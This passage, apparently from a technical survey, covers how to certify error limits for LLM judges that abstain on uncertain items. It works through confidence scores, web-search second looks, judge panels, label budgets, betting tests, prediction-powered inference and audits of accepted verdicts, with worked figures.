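A rerun of the original experiment could settle the question if it recorded the number of accepted labels and errors for each judge in each run. It could also vary the number of calibration labels. The preprint and the review version vary the number of simulated annotators and the choice of judges but keep the number of calibration labels fixed for each dataset, so they provide no direct evidence of how coverage depends on the calibration set's size.

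### What certification may have cost

The coverage and agreement figures remain useful even if the thresholds came from a different rule, because together they trace an approximate risk–coverage curve for the cascade. On TL;DR, the cascade agreed with people 86.1% of the time at 67.6% coverage, 90.9% at 55.7% and 95.6% at 28.9%. Interpolating between the first two points gives an ideal coverage of about 58% for a 90% agreement target.

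With 500 labels, the published algorithm should typically stop where agreement is about 96%. Coverage at that point on this curve is 29% or less, so certification would reduce coverage on TL;DR by at least 29 points, rather than the two points suggested by the comparison with GPT-4. On ChatArena at the 85% target, the same calculation gives an ideal coverage of about 67% and a certified coverage of at most 48%, a loss of about 20 points.

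These estimates are rough, because the mix of judges changes along the curve and the averages don't show differences between runs. They are probably too low, since a stricter threshold also leaves fewer labels for each test. A team calibrating a similar cascade on 500 labels should treat 55.7% on TL;DR as close to the ideal coverage and expect to certify much less. On a million pairs, a loss of 29 points would send another 290,000 pairs to people.

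## Recovering coverage with better confidence scores and a second look

A user with 500 labels can gain coverage without buying more by using a confidence score that better separates her judge's errors from its correct verdicts. She can also have the items the judge was unsure about judged again with new evidence, or use several judges for each item.

### Why a better ranking helps twice

The next table compares four confidence scores for the same invented judge, which is wrong on 20% of all items. The second row is the example judge from the earlier sections, and the third is a steeper variant whose risk is 0.20c² instead of 0.20c. The certified coverage figures use the normal approximation with 500 labels and α = δ = 0.10.

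| Risk at coverage c | AUROC | Ideal coverage | Slope at the limit | Certified coverage | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20c^0.6 | 0.64 | 31% | 0.19 | little or nothing | over 20 points |
| 0.20c | 0.71 | 50% | 0.20 | 36% | 14 points |
| 0.20c² | 0.81 | 71% | 0.28 | 63% | 8 points |
| Perfect ranking | 1.00 | 89% | 1.01 | 87% | 2 points |

The steeper variant's certified coverage is 27 points higher than the example judge's. Higher ideal coverage accounts for 21 of those points, because more of the variant's errors fall at the low-confidence end of the ranking. The other six come from a smaller coverage loss. Items just above its ideal threshold are wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%, so dropping them lowers the average error rate faster. The margin is also slightly narrower, because about 354 labels lie above the ideal threshold instead of 250.

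Even with unlimited labels, the example judge could decide only 50% of items within the limit, while 500 labels are enough to certify the variant on 63%. A judge with an AUROC of only 0.64 can decide 31% of items within the limit, but with 500 labels its user can usually certify almost none of them.

AUROC is only a rough guide to coverage, because it summarizes the whole ranking, while coverage depends on the part around the risk limit. A confidence score can have a higher AUROC and still place a few errors among its most confident verdicts. With a strict limit and few labels, those errors can reduce coverage to zero.

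### Simulated annotators

Simulated annotators, the score that Jung and colleagues introduced, imitates the way people check human labels: several annotators judge the same item, and their agreement shows how clear-cut it is. The user collects K example preferences from each of N annotators, typically five from each of five people, and each prompt asks the judge to predict one annotator's choice. If p_j(y) is the probability that the judge gives to answer y in prompt j, the confidence is

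s(x) = max over y of (1/N) · Σ p_j(y),

and the verdict is the answer with the highest average. If the five prompts give response A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.50, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.72. A single prompt might have given 0.95.

Jung and colleagues compared this score with simpler ones, using GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval and TL;DR. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's confidence and how often it agrees with people, measured over groups of verdicts with similar confidence.

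| Confidence score | AlpacaEval calibration error | AlpacaEval AUROC | TL;DR calibration error | TL;DR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of its own answer | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, individual annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

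Certified coverage depends only on how the score ranks the items, and that ranking improves by 0.08 on AlpacaEval and 0.02 on TL;DR, less than the large drop in calibration error might suggest.

For the random-label row, which serves as a control, Jung and colleagues kept the example items but replaced the annotators' choices with coin flips. On AlpacaEval, random labels still produced about three quarters of the AUROC gain, so most of the benefit there seems to come from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating real people. On TL;DR, they barely improved the ranking, and nearly all of the gain came from real preferences. Majority labels did almost as well as individual ones on both datasets, which helps teams that have only one label per item.

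More computation doesn't reliably produce a better ranking. With Mistral-7B, Jung and colleagues also tried scores computed by generating 20 chains of reasoning per item and measuring how much they differ. The best of these scores, semantic entropy, reached an AUROC of 0.572 on AlpacaEval and 0.650 on TL;DR, compared with 0.632 and 0.654 for five simulated annotators.

Extra annotators added little coverage for their cost. On ChatArena, going from one to five raised coverage by 2.3 points and added about 2.2 times the cost of a full GPT-4 pass. The single annotator also had example preferences in its prompt, so this comparison doesn't measure what the examples contribute. For a million pairs at the GPT-6 price of $12 per 1,000 judgments, the extra annotators would cost about $26,000 and yield 23,000 more verdicts, or $1.14 per verdict (calculated). A one-minute human review at $15 an hour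 costs 25 cents, so the extra annotators are worth paying for only where human labels are expensive.

### A learned score

Jin and colleagues train a small neural network to score items on which the judge agrees with people higher than items on which it doesn't. The network's inputs are the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example preferences. Training penalizes every pair of items scored in the wrong order and also requires a gap between the two scores, adjusting the size of the gap as it proceeds.

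The learned score improves the ranking a good deal. For Llama3-70B, AUROC rises from 0.616 with simulated annotators to 0.705 on AlpacaEval, and from 0.605 to 0.681 on TL;DR. Coverage at an 85% target rises much less, by 0 to 6 points across two cascades and four datasets. Success rates also rise, so some of the improvement went into agreement rather than coverage.

The learned score requires many labels and a lot of computation. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 3,000 examples per dataset, each labeled by whether the judge agreed with a person. If the example judge's user instead added 3,000 labels to her 500 for calibration, her certified coverage would rise from 36% to 45% by the normal approximation, without any new score. The method as defined also runs the judge on every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. With five annotators and five examples each, it needs 155 prompts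 per item (calculated), compared with five for simulated annotators.

### A second look with web evidence

The judge with web search that Badshah and colleagues studied gets a second chance at the items it was unsure about. It decides whether a model's answer to a factual question is correct, in up to three steps:

1. The judge answers from memory. If its uncertainty is at or below a threshold t₁, the system accepts the verdict.
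2. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The judge answers again, and the system accepts the new verdict if its uncertainty is at or below a second threshold t₂.
3. If the judge is still unsure, it abstains.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities the judge assigns to "true" and "false". For each pair of thresholds, the calibration pools accepted items and errors from all steps and computes one binomial upper bound. A pooled test like this would have helped the cascade of Jung and colleagues.

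The main results use 1,000 calibration labels from each of four datasets, with δ = 0.05 and 100 random splits. The judges are four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows Qwen3-8B judging its own answers at a risk limit of 20%. Natural Questions contains real search queries, and PopQA includes many questions about obscure subjects.

| Dataset | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search | Coverage, memory only | Coverage with both steps | Measured error |
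|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% | 16% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% | 18% |
| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% | 18% |

These gains are far larger than any from a better score on ChatArena, and they have a different cause. Search makes the judge right more often, which raises the ideal coverage. On PopQA, search doubled the judge's accuracy, and at a 20% limit the judge no longer needed to abstain.

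Results were weaker at stricter limits and for answers that were harder to judge. At a 10% limit, coverage rose from 28% to 63% on TriviaQA but only from 0% to 4% on HotpotQA. When the judge assessed answers from a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B, coverage at the 20% limit was 47% on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

For all judges and datasets, the average error stayed below the limit by about the expected margin. On TriviaQA with a 10% limit, the judge accepted about 630 of the 1,000 calibration items. The expected margin for that many accepted items is two percentage points, and the measured error was 8%. The cascade results of Jung and colleagues showed no such gap between the limit and the measured error.

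Some of the gain has little to do with the evidence. Badshah and colleagues ran two controls with the same calibration but no search results. In one, the judge checked its own first verdict. In the other, it received the second-step prompt with the space for evidence left empty.

| Dataset and risk limit | Memory only | Checks itself | Empty evidence | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, α = 0.10 | 28% | 32% | 38% | 63% |
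| TriviaQA, α = 0.20 | 59% | 60% | 83% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, α = 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 4% |
| HotpotQA, α = 0.20 | 5% | 7% | 57% | 74% |

Having the judge check itself hardly helped. But on HotpotQA at the 20% limit, the prompt with empty evidence produced 52 of the 69 points gained. Badshah and colleagues write that the controls without retrieval reached at most 7% there, but that is true only of the self-check. A possible reason for the jump is that a judge given no search results rejects answers more readily, and a small model's answers to such questions are often wrong. Given the size of the gain, a user has reason to try changing the prompt before paying for searches.

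Search results also change over time, and the guarantee assumes that they don't. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two datasets about three months later. The new top-three lists shared fewer than half their pages with the old ones, yet coverage with the old thresholds changed by at most six points and the average error stayed within the limit.

### What correcting the search costs

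In their main results, Badshah and colleagues tested every pair of uncertainty values in the calibration set at the full δ and kept the pair with the highest coverage. A set of 1,000 items can have a million such pairs.

They also report a version with a Bonferroni correction. With a million pairs and a 10% limit, a pair would need at least 160 accepted labels with no errors (calculated). The table shows coverage before and after the correction, again for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers with search.

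| Dataset | α = 0.10 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% → 1% | 91% → 64% | 100% → 93% |
| Natural Questions | 2% → 0% | 24% → 0% | 82% → 5% |
| PopQA | 87% → 0% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| HotpotQA | 4% → 0% | 49% → 0% | 74% → 30% |

On TriviaQA at a 10% limit, the two-step judge covers 1% of items after correction, while the judge working from memory covers 28%. The 28% is uncorrected, but correcting it would reduce coverage much less, because a single threshold can use fixed-sequence testing instead of a correction for a million pairs of thresholds. At the 20% limit, the second look still increases coverage after the correction on every dataset except Natural Questions.

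Badshah and colleagues are right that the correction is far too strict. Their claim that the coverage a user could certify is much closer to the uncorrected figures is harder to accept at strict limits. On PopQA at α = 0.10, the uncorrected judge covered 87% of items with an average error of 9%. With about 870 accepted labels, the true error rate should vary by about one point between calibration sets. It would then exceed the 10% limit for roughly one set in six, instead of the one in twenty that δ allows. Because the reported average is rounded, the share of sets over the limit could be anywhere from 6% to 30% (calculated).

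A user can avoid most of this penalty by using unlabeled items to choose a single sequence of pairs in advance, as in the pooled test of a cascade. She may miss the best pair but keeps the guarantee.

### Training the score on the calibration labels

In the same study, Badshah and colleagues replaced entropy with scores trained to predict whether the judge's verdict is right. One score came from a probe, a small network that takes the judge's internal activations as input. The other came from an adapter, a small set of weights added to the judge and trained for this prediction. Neither needed extra labels. The researchers split the calibration set into five parts and used a model trained on four of them to score the fifth.

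| Dataset and risk limit | Entropy | Probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, α = 0.05 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| TriviaQA, α = 0.10 | 63% | 14% | 70% |
| Natural Questions, α = 0.10 | 2% | 7% | 28% |
| PopQA, α = 0.05 | 0% | 31% | 71% |
| HotpotQA, α = 0.10 | 4% | 2% | 44% |
| HotpotQA, α = 0.15 | 49% | 47% | 76% |

The adapter is the best evidence that a better score can recover a lot of coverage. But a different score can also reduce coverage. On TriviaQA, the probe's coverage was 49 points lower than plain entropy's at a 10% limit, though the two were about equal at 15%. The loss at 10% probably occurred because the probe ranked a few errors among its most confident verdicts.

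These results also give a rough measure of the slope effect on a real judge. Between risk limits of 10% and 20% on HotpotQA, coverage rose by 70 points with entropy and by 51 with the adapter. The adapter's curve is therefore steeper, with a slope of about 0.20, compared with 0.14 for entropy. At the 15% limit, the slope formula gives a coverage loss of about 19 points for entropy and 11 for the adapter. By this estimate, about 8 of the 27 points gained at that limit come from a smaller coverage loss and the rest from higher ideal coverage (all calculated).

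A direct measurement would require varying the number of labels for both scores. Badshah et al. varied the number of labels only with entropy, while Jung et al. and Jin et al. kept it fixed when they compared scores. Gogulapati varied both the number of labels and the score, but for an image classifier.

Training on the calibration labels also weakens the guarantee. The binomial bound assumes a score fixed before anyone looked at those labels. Here each item's score depends on the labels of other calibration items, and new items may get their scores from a model that scored none of the calibration items. The measured errors stayed within the limits on average, so the effect is probably small. A user who wants the strict guarantee has to train on separate labels.

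### Several judges on every item

A panel asks several judges about each item and combines their answers. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to combine them, including score averaging and decision voting. Score averaging takes the mean of the judges' preference probabilities and applies one threshold to it. In decision voting, each judge votes only if its own confidence exceeds a shared threshold, and the panel gives a verdict when at least two of three judges vote the same way.

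The third method is for panels of different models. A shared threshold works badly for them because one model's probabilities may stay close to 0.5 while another's vary widely. The first model then almost always abstains. Cheng and colleagues therefore calibrate each judge separately, keep only the ratios between the resulting thresholds, and multiply them all by a common factor t. They look for the smallest t at which the whole panel meets the limit.

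Cheng and colleagues used 600 pairs of chatbot replies from each of three dialogue collections, labeled by three members of the research team. They calibrated on half of each collection's pairs, about 300 before removing ties. Their guarantee is marginal, and it limits a different quantity from the guarantees in the other studies. They divide the number of accepted wrong verdicts by the number of all pairs, including those on which the panel abstained, so a judge that gives verdicts on 20% of pairs and gets half of them wrong meets a 10% limit.

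The table converts their results into the error rate among accepted verdicts. Its panel uses decision voting among three runs of one model with different prompts and random seeds.

| Dialogues | Single judge, coverage | Single judge, error among accepted | Panel, coverage | Panel, error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 81.5% | 12% | 97.3% | 10% |
| Social chat | 34.6% | 30% | 49.5% | 20% |
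| English exam dialogues | 46.3% | 20% | 56.6% | 14% |

The panel covered more pairs than the single judge on all three datasets and was right more often on the pairs it accepted, so its votes rank items better. But on social chat, one in five of its accepted verdicts was wrong, which falls short of a 90% agreement target. When used as a single judge's score, the two-order average from *SCOPE* added at most about three points of coverage over plain probabilities.

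Three different models covered fewer of the social chat pairs than three runs of the strongest one. They covered 36.4% with a shared threshold and 46.2% with the ratio method. Cheng and colleagues say the ratio method has the highest coverage of the valid methods, but on social chat that is true only among panels of different models.

Their definition of risk does have the advantage that the standard proof works, because abstaining never counts as an error and so the risk can only fall as the threshold gets stricter. The proof doesn't quite work for the ratio method, which fits the ratios to the calibration labels and then uses the same labels to find t. The user could instead set each judge's threshold so that all judges accept the same share of unlabeled items, which would remove the problem without requiring more labels.

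To get a calibration-conditional guarantee, she could treat the panel as one judge, use its average probability as the confidence score, and run the ordinary binomial test. Unlike a cascade, this would use only one threshold, so she wouldn't have to split δ, but every item would need three calls.

### Choosing a score uses labels too

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) argues that a stronger judge or a larger pool can add information, but selecting and validating either one uses labels that calibration also needs. The paper proposes choosing from a short list of panels and checking that the labels support the more complex ones.

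The same applies to confidence scores. Suppose the example judge's user tries four scores on her 500 calibration labels and keeps the one that certifies the most coverage. To preserve the guarantee, she has to test each at δ/4. If all four are equally good, her certified coverage falls from 36% to 22%. If one is as good as the steeper variant, she certifies 57%. That is six points less than if she had picked it from the start, but 21 more than with her old score (by the normal approximation). Trying a few quite different scores can be worth it, but comparing many similar ones is likely to lose more coverage than it gains.

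## Recovering coverage by spending human labels differently

A user can also recover coverage by labeling more items or by choosing more carefully which ones to label. Because an AI judge is supposed to save human time, the user first needs to know how many labels are worth collecting.

### How many labels to buy

By the loss formula, coverage loss is roughly K/√N for N labels, where K depends on the judge. For the example judge at α = δ = 0.10, K is about 2.7. With M items to judge, the human work that depends on N is the labels plus the extra reviews:

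N + M · K/√N.

This total is smallest when one more label saves exactly one review, which happens at

N = (M · K/2)^(2/3).

The table applies this to the example judge. It leaves out the half of all items that people would review even at the ideal threshold.

| Items to judge | Best number of labels | Extra reviews at that number | Labels plus extra reviews | Same total with 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
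| 10,000 | 570 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 100,000 | 2,600 | 5,300 | 7,900 | 12,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 24,500 | 37,000 | 122,000 |

The 500 labels commonly used in judge studies are about right for a batch of 10,000 items but far too few for a million. With 500 labels, adding one more saves about 120 reviews in a batch of a million but only about one in a batch of 10,000.

The user won't know K exactly, but a rough guess is good enough. Buying half or twice the best number of labels raises the total by only 11% to 14%.

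The formula assumes that a label costs the same as a review. If the user has three people label each calibration item but only one person review each escalated item, a label costs three times as much as a review, and the best numbers of labels fall by about half. If the calibration items come from the batch she needs to judge anyway, the best numbers for the example judge rise to about 900, 4,200 and 19,000, because about half of those items would have gone to a reviewer regardless. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) counts costs this way for a cheap language model that processes the records on which its confidence is high and leaves the rest to an expensive one. The total includes the records that the expensive model labels for calibration.

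The formula also fails for small calibration sets. For 2,000 items it gives about 195 labels, with which the example judge usually certifies nothing. For 10,000 items, the total calculated from the exact losses in the earlier table is about 2,000 with either 500 or 1,000 labels, so the user could reasonably choose a number in between.

### Labeling only items the judge might decide

If the example judge's user spreads 500 labels evenly over all items, about 325 of them fall on items below the threshold she ends up with, and those labels don't count toward the test.

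She can avoid much of this waste by drawing all 500 calibration items from the most confident half, since the confidence scores are available before labeling. Above any threshold in that half, the labels are still a random sample of the accepted items, so the binomial test and fixed-sequence testing work as before. Each threshold gets as many accepted labels as it would from 1,000 labels spread over all items. The example judge's certified coverage rises from 35% to 40%, which means 50,000 fewer reviews per million pairs.

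Labeling only the top half of items limits coverage if the judge turns out to be better than expected. The steeper variant could decide 71% of items within the limit, but the user couldn't certify more than 50%. A safer cutoff at 70% of items raises the example judge's coverage to about 38% (by the normal approximation).

In *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) give each item x its own probability q(x) of being labeled. An error found on a labeled item counts 1/q(x) times, so that rarely labeled items keep their proper weight in the total. They show that the best probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the item's loss, which is √(e(1 − e)) for a judge that errs on the item with probability e. An item with a 20% chance of error should therefore be labeled about four times as often as one with a 1% chance, which concentrates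 the labels near the threshold.

Choosing items this way adds little to the simple cutoff for the example judge. Even if the user knew every item's error probability, it would reduce the variance of the estimated risk at the ideal threshold by only about 13% compared with random draws from the accepted items (calculated). She would also have to give up the exact binomial test, because weighted errors are not simple counts. A bad guess about which items are risky can make the estimate worse, since an error on an item with a 2% labeling probability counts as 50 errors.

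Xu and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on ImageNet photographs, where the model returns a set of possible labels. With a 10% risk limit and a labeling budget of 30% of the items, their method got closer to the ideal setting than random labeling did with the same number of labels. Their proof assumes that risk never rises as the rule becomes more cautious, but the error rate among accepted verdicts can rise, so an abstaining judge would also need fixed-sequence testing.

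### Adding labels in batches

A user who doesn't know how good her judge is may want to label a few items, run the test, and label more if it fails. Repeating the ordinary binomial test gives a bad threshold extra chances to pass. If she tests at 250 accepted labels and again at 500, a threshold with exactly 10% risk passes about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for a single test (by the normal approximation).

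If she plans only two tests, she can run each at δ/2. Xu and colleagues use a betting test, which stays valid however often she looks. She starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and updates it after each accepted label:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + b · (α − E)),

where E is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one, and b is the size of the bet. With α = 0.10 and b = 1/3, a correct verdict raises her wealth by 3.3% and a wrong one reduces it by 30%. If the true error rate is α or higher, her wealth can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. She can therefore check after every label and certify the threshold once her wealth reaches 10. She may change the bet along the way, as long as she uses only earlier labels to set it.

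This flexibility requires more labels when the judge's true risk is close to the limit. For a threshold with a true risk of 7%, the betting test has an even chance of passing by about 300 accepted labels, compared with about 170 for a single binomial test. A threshold with a true risk of 2% passes the betting test after about 45 accepted labels on average. The betting-test figures are calculated for the best bet size. Testing in batches is therefore most useful when the user has little idea of the judge's error rate. If she has a good estimate, fixing the number of labels in advance is better.

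*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies the same kind of guarantee for models that return sets of answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk must stay within the limit at every calibration set size at once. Another goal is for the risk to approach the limit as labels accumulate.

Zeighami and colleagues combine a betting test with labeling only above the threshold. Their method, BARGAIN, has several versions. The one for a fixed label budget works as follows:

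1. Use the confidence scores of all items to list candidate thresholds, strictest first.
2. Draw a random item from those above the current threshold, get its label and update the test.
3. Repeat step 2 until the threshold passes, then move to the next one.
4. When the budget runs out, certify the last threshold that passed.

The user can reuse labels from stricter thresholds for looser ones. This procedure also makes the choice of starting threshold less of a problem. After an early error, the user draws more items above the same threshold, so she uses some extra labels instead of losing most of her coverage.

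Zeighami and colleagues report that BARGAIN reduced the use of the expensive model by up to 86% more than SUPG, an earlier method, on eight datasets. A team that already uses the binomial bound should expect a much smaller gain. SUPG's guarantee holds only for large samples, and in some cases the method missed the target more than 75% of the time when δ was 10%. The paper's other baseline uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a very loose bound at low error rates. At α = δ = 0.10, Hoeffding's inequality requires at least 116 accepted labels with no errors to certify even one threshold, while the binomial bound requires 22 (calculated).

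BARGAIN's task is close to AI judging because it also sets a confidence threshold for a language model. But its labels come from a more expensive model, which can label a few more records at any moment. Human annotators usually work in batches, so a team would probably test after every 50 or 100 labels.

### Using another model's labels

Unlabeled items are nearly free, and a stronger AI model can predict how people would label them. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, use such predictions without trusting them. Let L be 1 if the human label shows an error and 0 otherwise, and let L̃ be the same quantity based on the predicted label. They estimate the risk as

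average of L̃ over the unlabeled items + average of (L − L̃) over the labeled items.

The first average is very precise because it covers thousands of items. The second corrects for the mistakes in the predicted labels, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor.

For pairwise verdicts without ties, L and L̃ differ exactly when the stronger model disagrees with the human. If they disagree on a share d of the accepted items, the correction has a variance of at most d per label, compared with 0.09 for ordinary labels at 10% risk. The predictions are therefore sure to help only if d is below about 9%. With d at 5%, 500 human labels would give the same precision as about 900 without predictions, and the example judge's certified coverage would rise from 36% to about 40% (calculated). Predicting labels for 50,000 pairs with GPT-6 would cost about $600 at the price given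 earlier.

These figures rely on the normal approximation, which is risky with few labels. When Einbinder and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with 130 labeled images, their method missed its target in 18% of runs, above the allowed failure probability of 10%.

They also offer a strict version for errors that are either present or absent. It splits δ between the two averages, puts a binomial bound on each, and counts only corrections that raise the risk. On ImageNet, this version did better than human labels alone when there were few human labels. This was partly because the predicted labels in this experiment could never show an error that the true labels didn't, so ignoring corrections that lower the risk did no harm.

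An AI judge doesn't have this advantage. The strict version limits the share of the judge's verdicts that either the human or the stronger model rejects. If the stronger model wrongly rejects 3% of the accepted verdicts, this alone adds three points to the measured risk. The example judge's margin with 500 labels is 2.4 points at the ideal threshold, so the correction would lose more coverage than it could recover (calculated).

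Einbinder and colleagues also propose a general version whose guarantee holds for any sample size and counts corrections in both directions, but it needs more labels. In their second experiment, a language model classified movie reviews and stopped reading once it was confident enough. With 300 human labels, the general version never let the model stop early, while the strict version for present-or-absent errors usually let it stop earlier than human labels alone did. With 4,000 labels, the general version also did better than human labels alone. A team with only a few hundred labels may therefore find that neither version helps its judge.

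### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how much such predicted labels can help. They consider a team that wants to estimate a model's average score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. The team has a few human scores and any number of scores from an AI judge. If ρ is the correlation between the human scores and the judge's scores, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

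1/(1 − ρ²)

times their number. They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human scores no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, provided that the judge agrees at least half the time. In that case, the AI judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even if it scores millions of answers.

In their experiments, the possible gains were often well below this limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, strong judges exceeded a factor of two only when evaluating the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 never exceeded it. Replacing the judge's yes-or-no scores with its probabilities increased the gains on MMLU, but they were still below a factor of two for models about as strong as the judge.

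The result is about estimating a score, but most of the argument also applies to certifying a threshold, because the agreement rate among accepted verdicts is also an average score. Here the cheap judge is the model under evaluation, and the stronger model that predicts the human labels takes the place of the paper's AI judge. Near the threshold, the cheap judge agrees with people on about 90% of the accepted items. If the stronger model's predictions match the human labels on no more than 90% of those items, they can at best double the value of the labels.

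For the example judge, this would raise certified coverage from 36% to about 40%, as much as 500 more labels would (by the normal approximation). The 40% figure is a guide to what is possible, not a proven limit on coverage, because the theorem covers unbiased estimates and a threshold test uses an upper bound.

The limit is looser if the stronger model is more accurate on the accepted items. If it makes half as many mistakes as the cheap judge, it could make the human labels worth up to four times as many labels. But then it may make more sense to use the stronger model as a judge, at least for the items that would otherwise go to people.

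The limit also assumes that the team picks the labeled items at random from all the items it wants to evaluate, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from choosing items by confidence. But when Dorner and colleagues sampled separately within groups of items, adding the judge's scores still rarely gave a gain of more than a factor of two for the strongest models.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies a related idea to AI judges by building their true and false positive rates into the estimate of a model's performance. It does not certify a confidence threshold either.

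### Reusing the labels from escalated items

Once the judge is in use, people label every item it escalates. On a million pairs, the example judge's user soon has hundreds of thousands of these labels, compared with the 500 she started with. She might expect to use them to certify a looser threshold.

On their own, these labels don't help her, because they all come from below the current threshold and give no information about the accepted verdicts. They give her the error rate of the items just below the threshold almost exactly, but for the example judge at 36% coverage that rate is about 14%, which is above the limit. She can accept those items only if the error rate of the more confident verdicts is far enough below the limit to offset theirs, and her only evidence about that rate is her original calibration set.

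She can fix this by having people audit a small random sample of the accepted verdicts as well. Xu and colleagues' method similarly requires every item to have some minimum chance of being labeled.

Suppose she judges a first batch of 100,000 pairs at 36% coverage. People review the other 64,000, and she has them audit 1,000 of the 36,000 accepted verdicts. In a typical case, 7.2% of the audited verdicts are wrong, and the upper bound on their error rate is about 8.2%. The 10,000 escalated pairs with the highest confidence have an error rate of 16.4%, which she knows almost exactly because people have labeled them all. Accepting these as well would bring coverage to 46%, with a risk of at most

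(36 × 8.2% + 10 × 16.4%) / 46 ≈ 10%.

She can therefore use the looser threshold for the remaining 900,000 pairs, so 1,000 audits save about 90,000 reviews. Ordinary calibration would need about 5,000 labels to reach 46% coverage (all figures calculated with the normal approximation). Searching for the new threshold requires almost no extra labels, because the same bound on the audited verdicts applies to every looser threshold.

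If she wants both thresholds to be within the limit with probability 1 − δ, she has to split δ between them. If she used half of δ for the second threshold, these audits would still allow about 45% coverage.

The audit works only if she picks the verdicts at random. Checking only verdicts that someone complained about would make the judge look worse than it is, and checking only easy ones would make it look better. Reviewers should label audited and escalated items the same way, without seeing the judge's verdict, since they might otherwise tend to agree with it. Later pairs also have to resemble the first batch. If the judge starts making more mistakes on its confident verdicts, the labels from escalated items won't show it, so she should keep auditing a few accepted verdicts in every batch.
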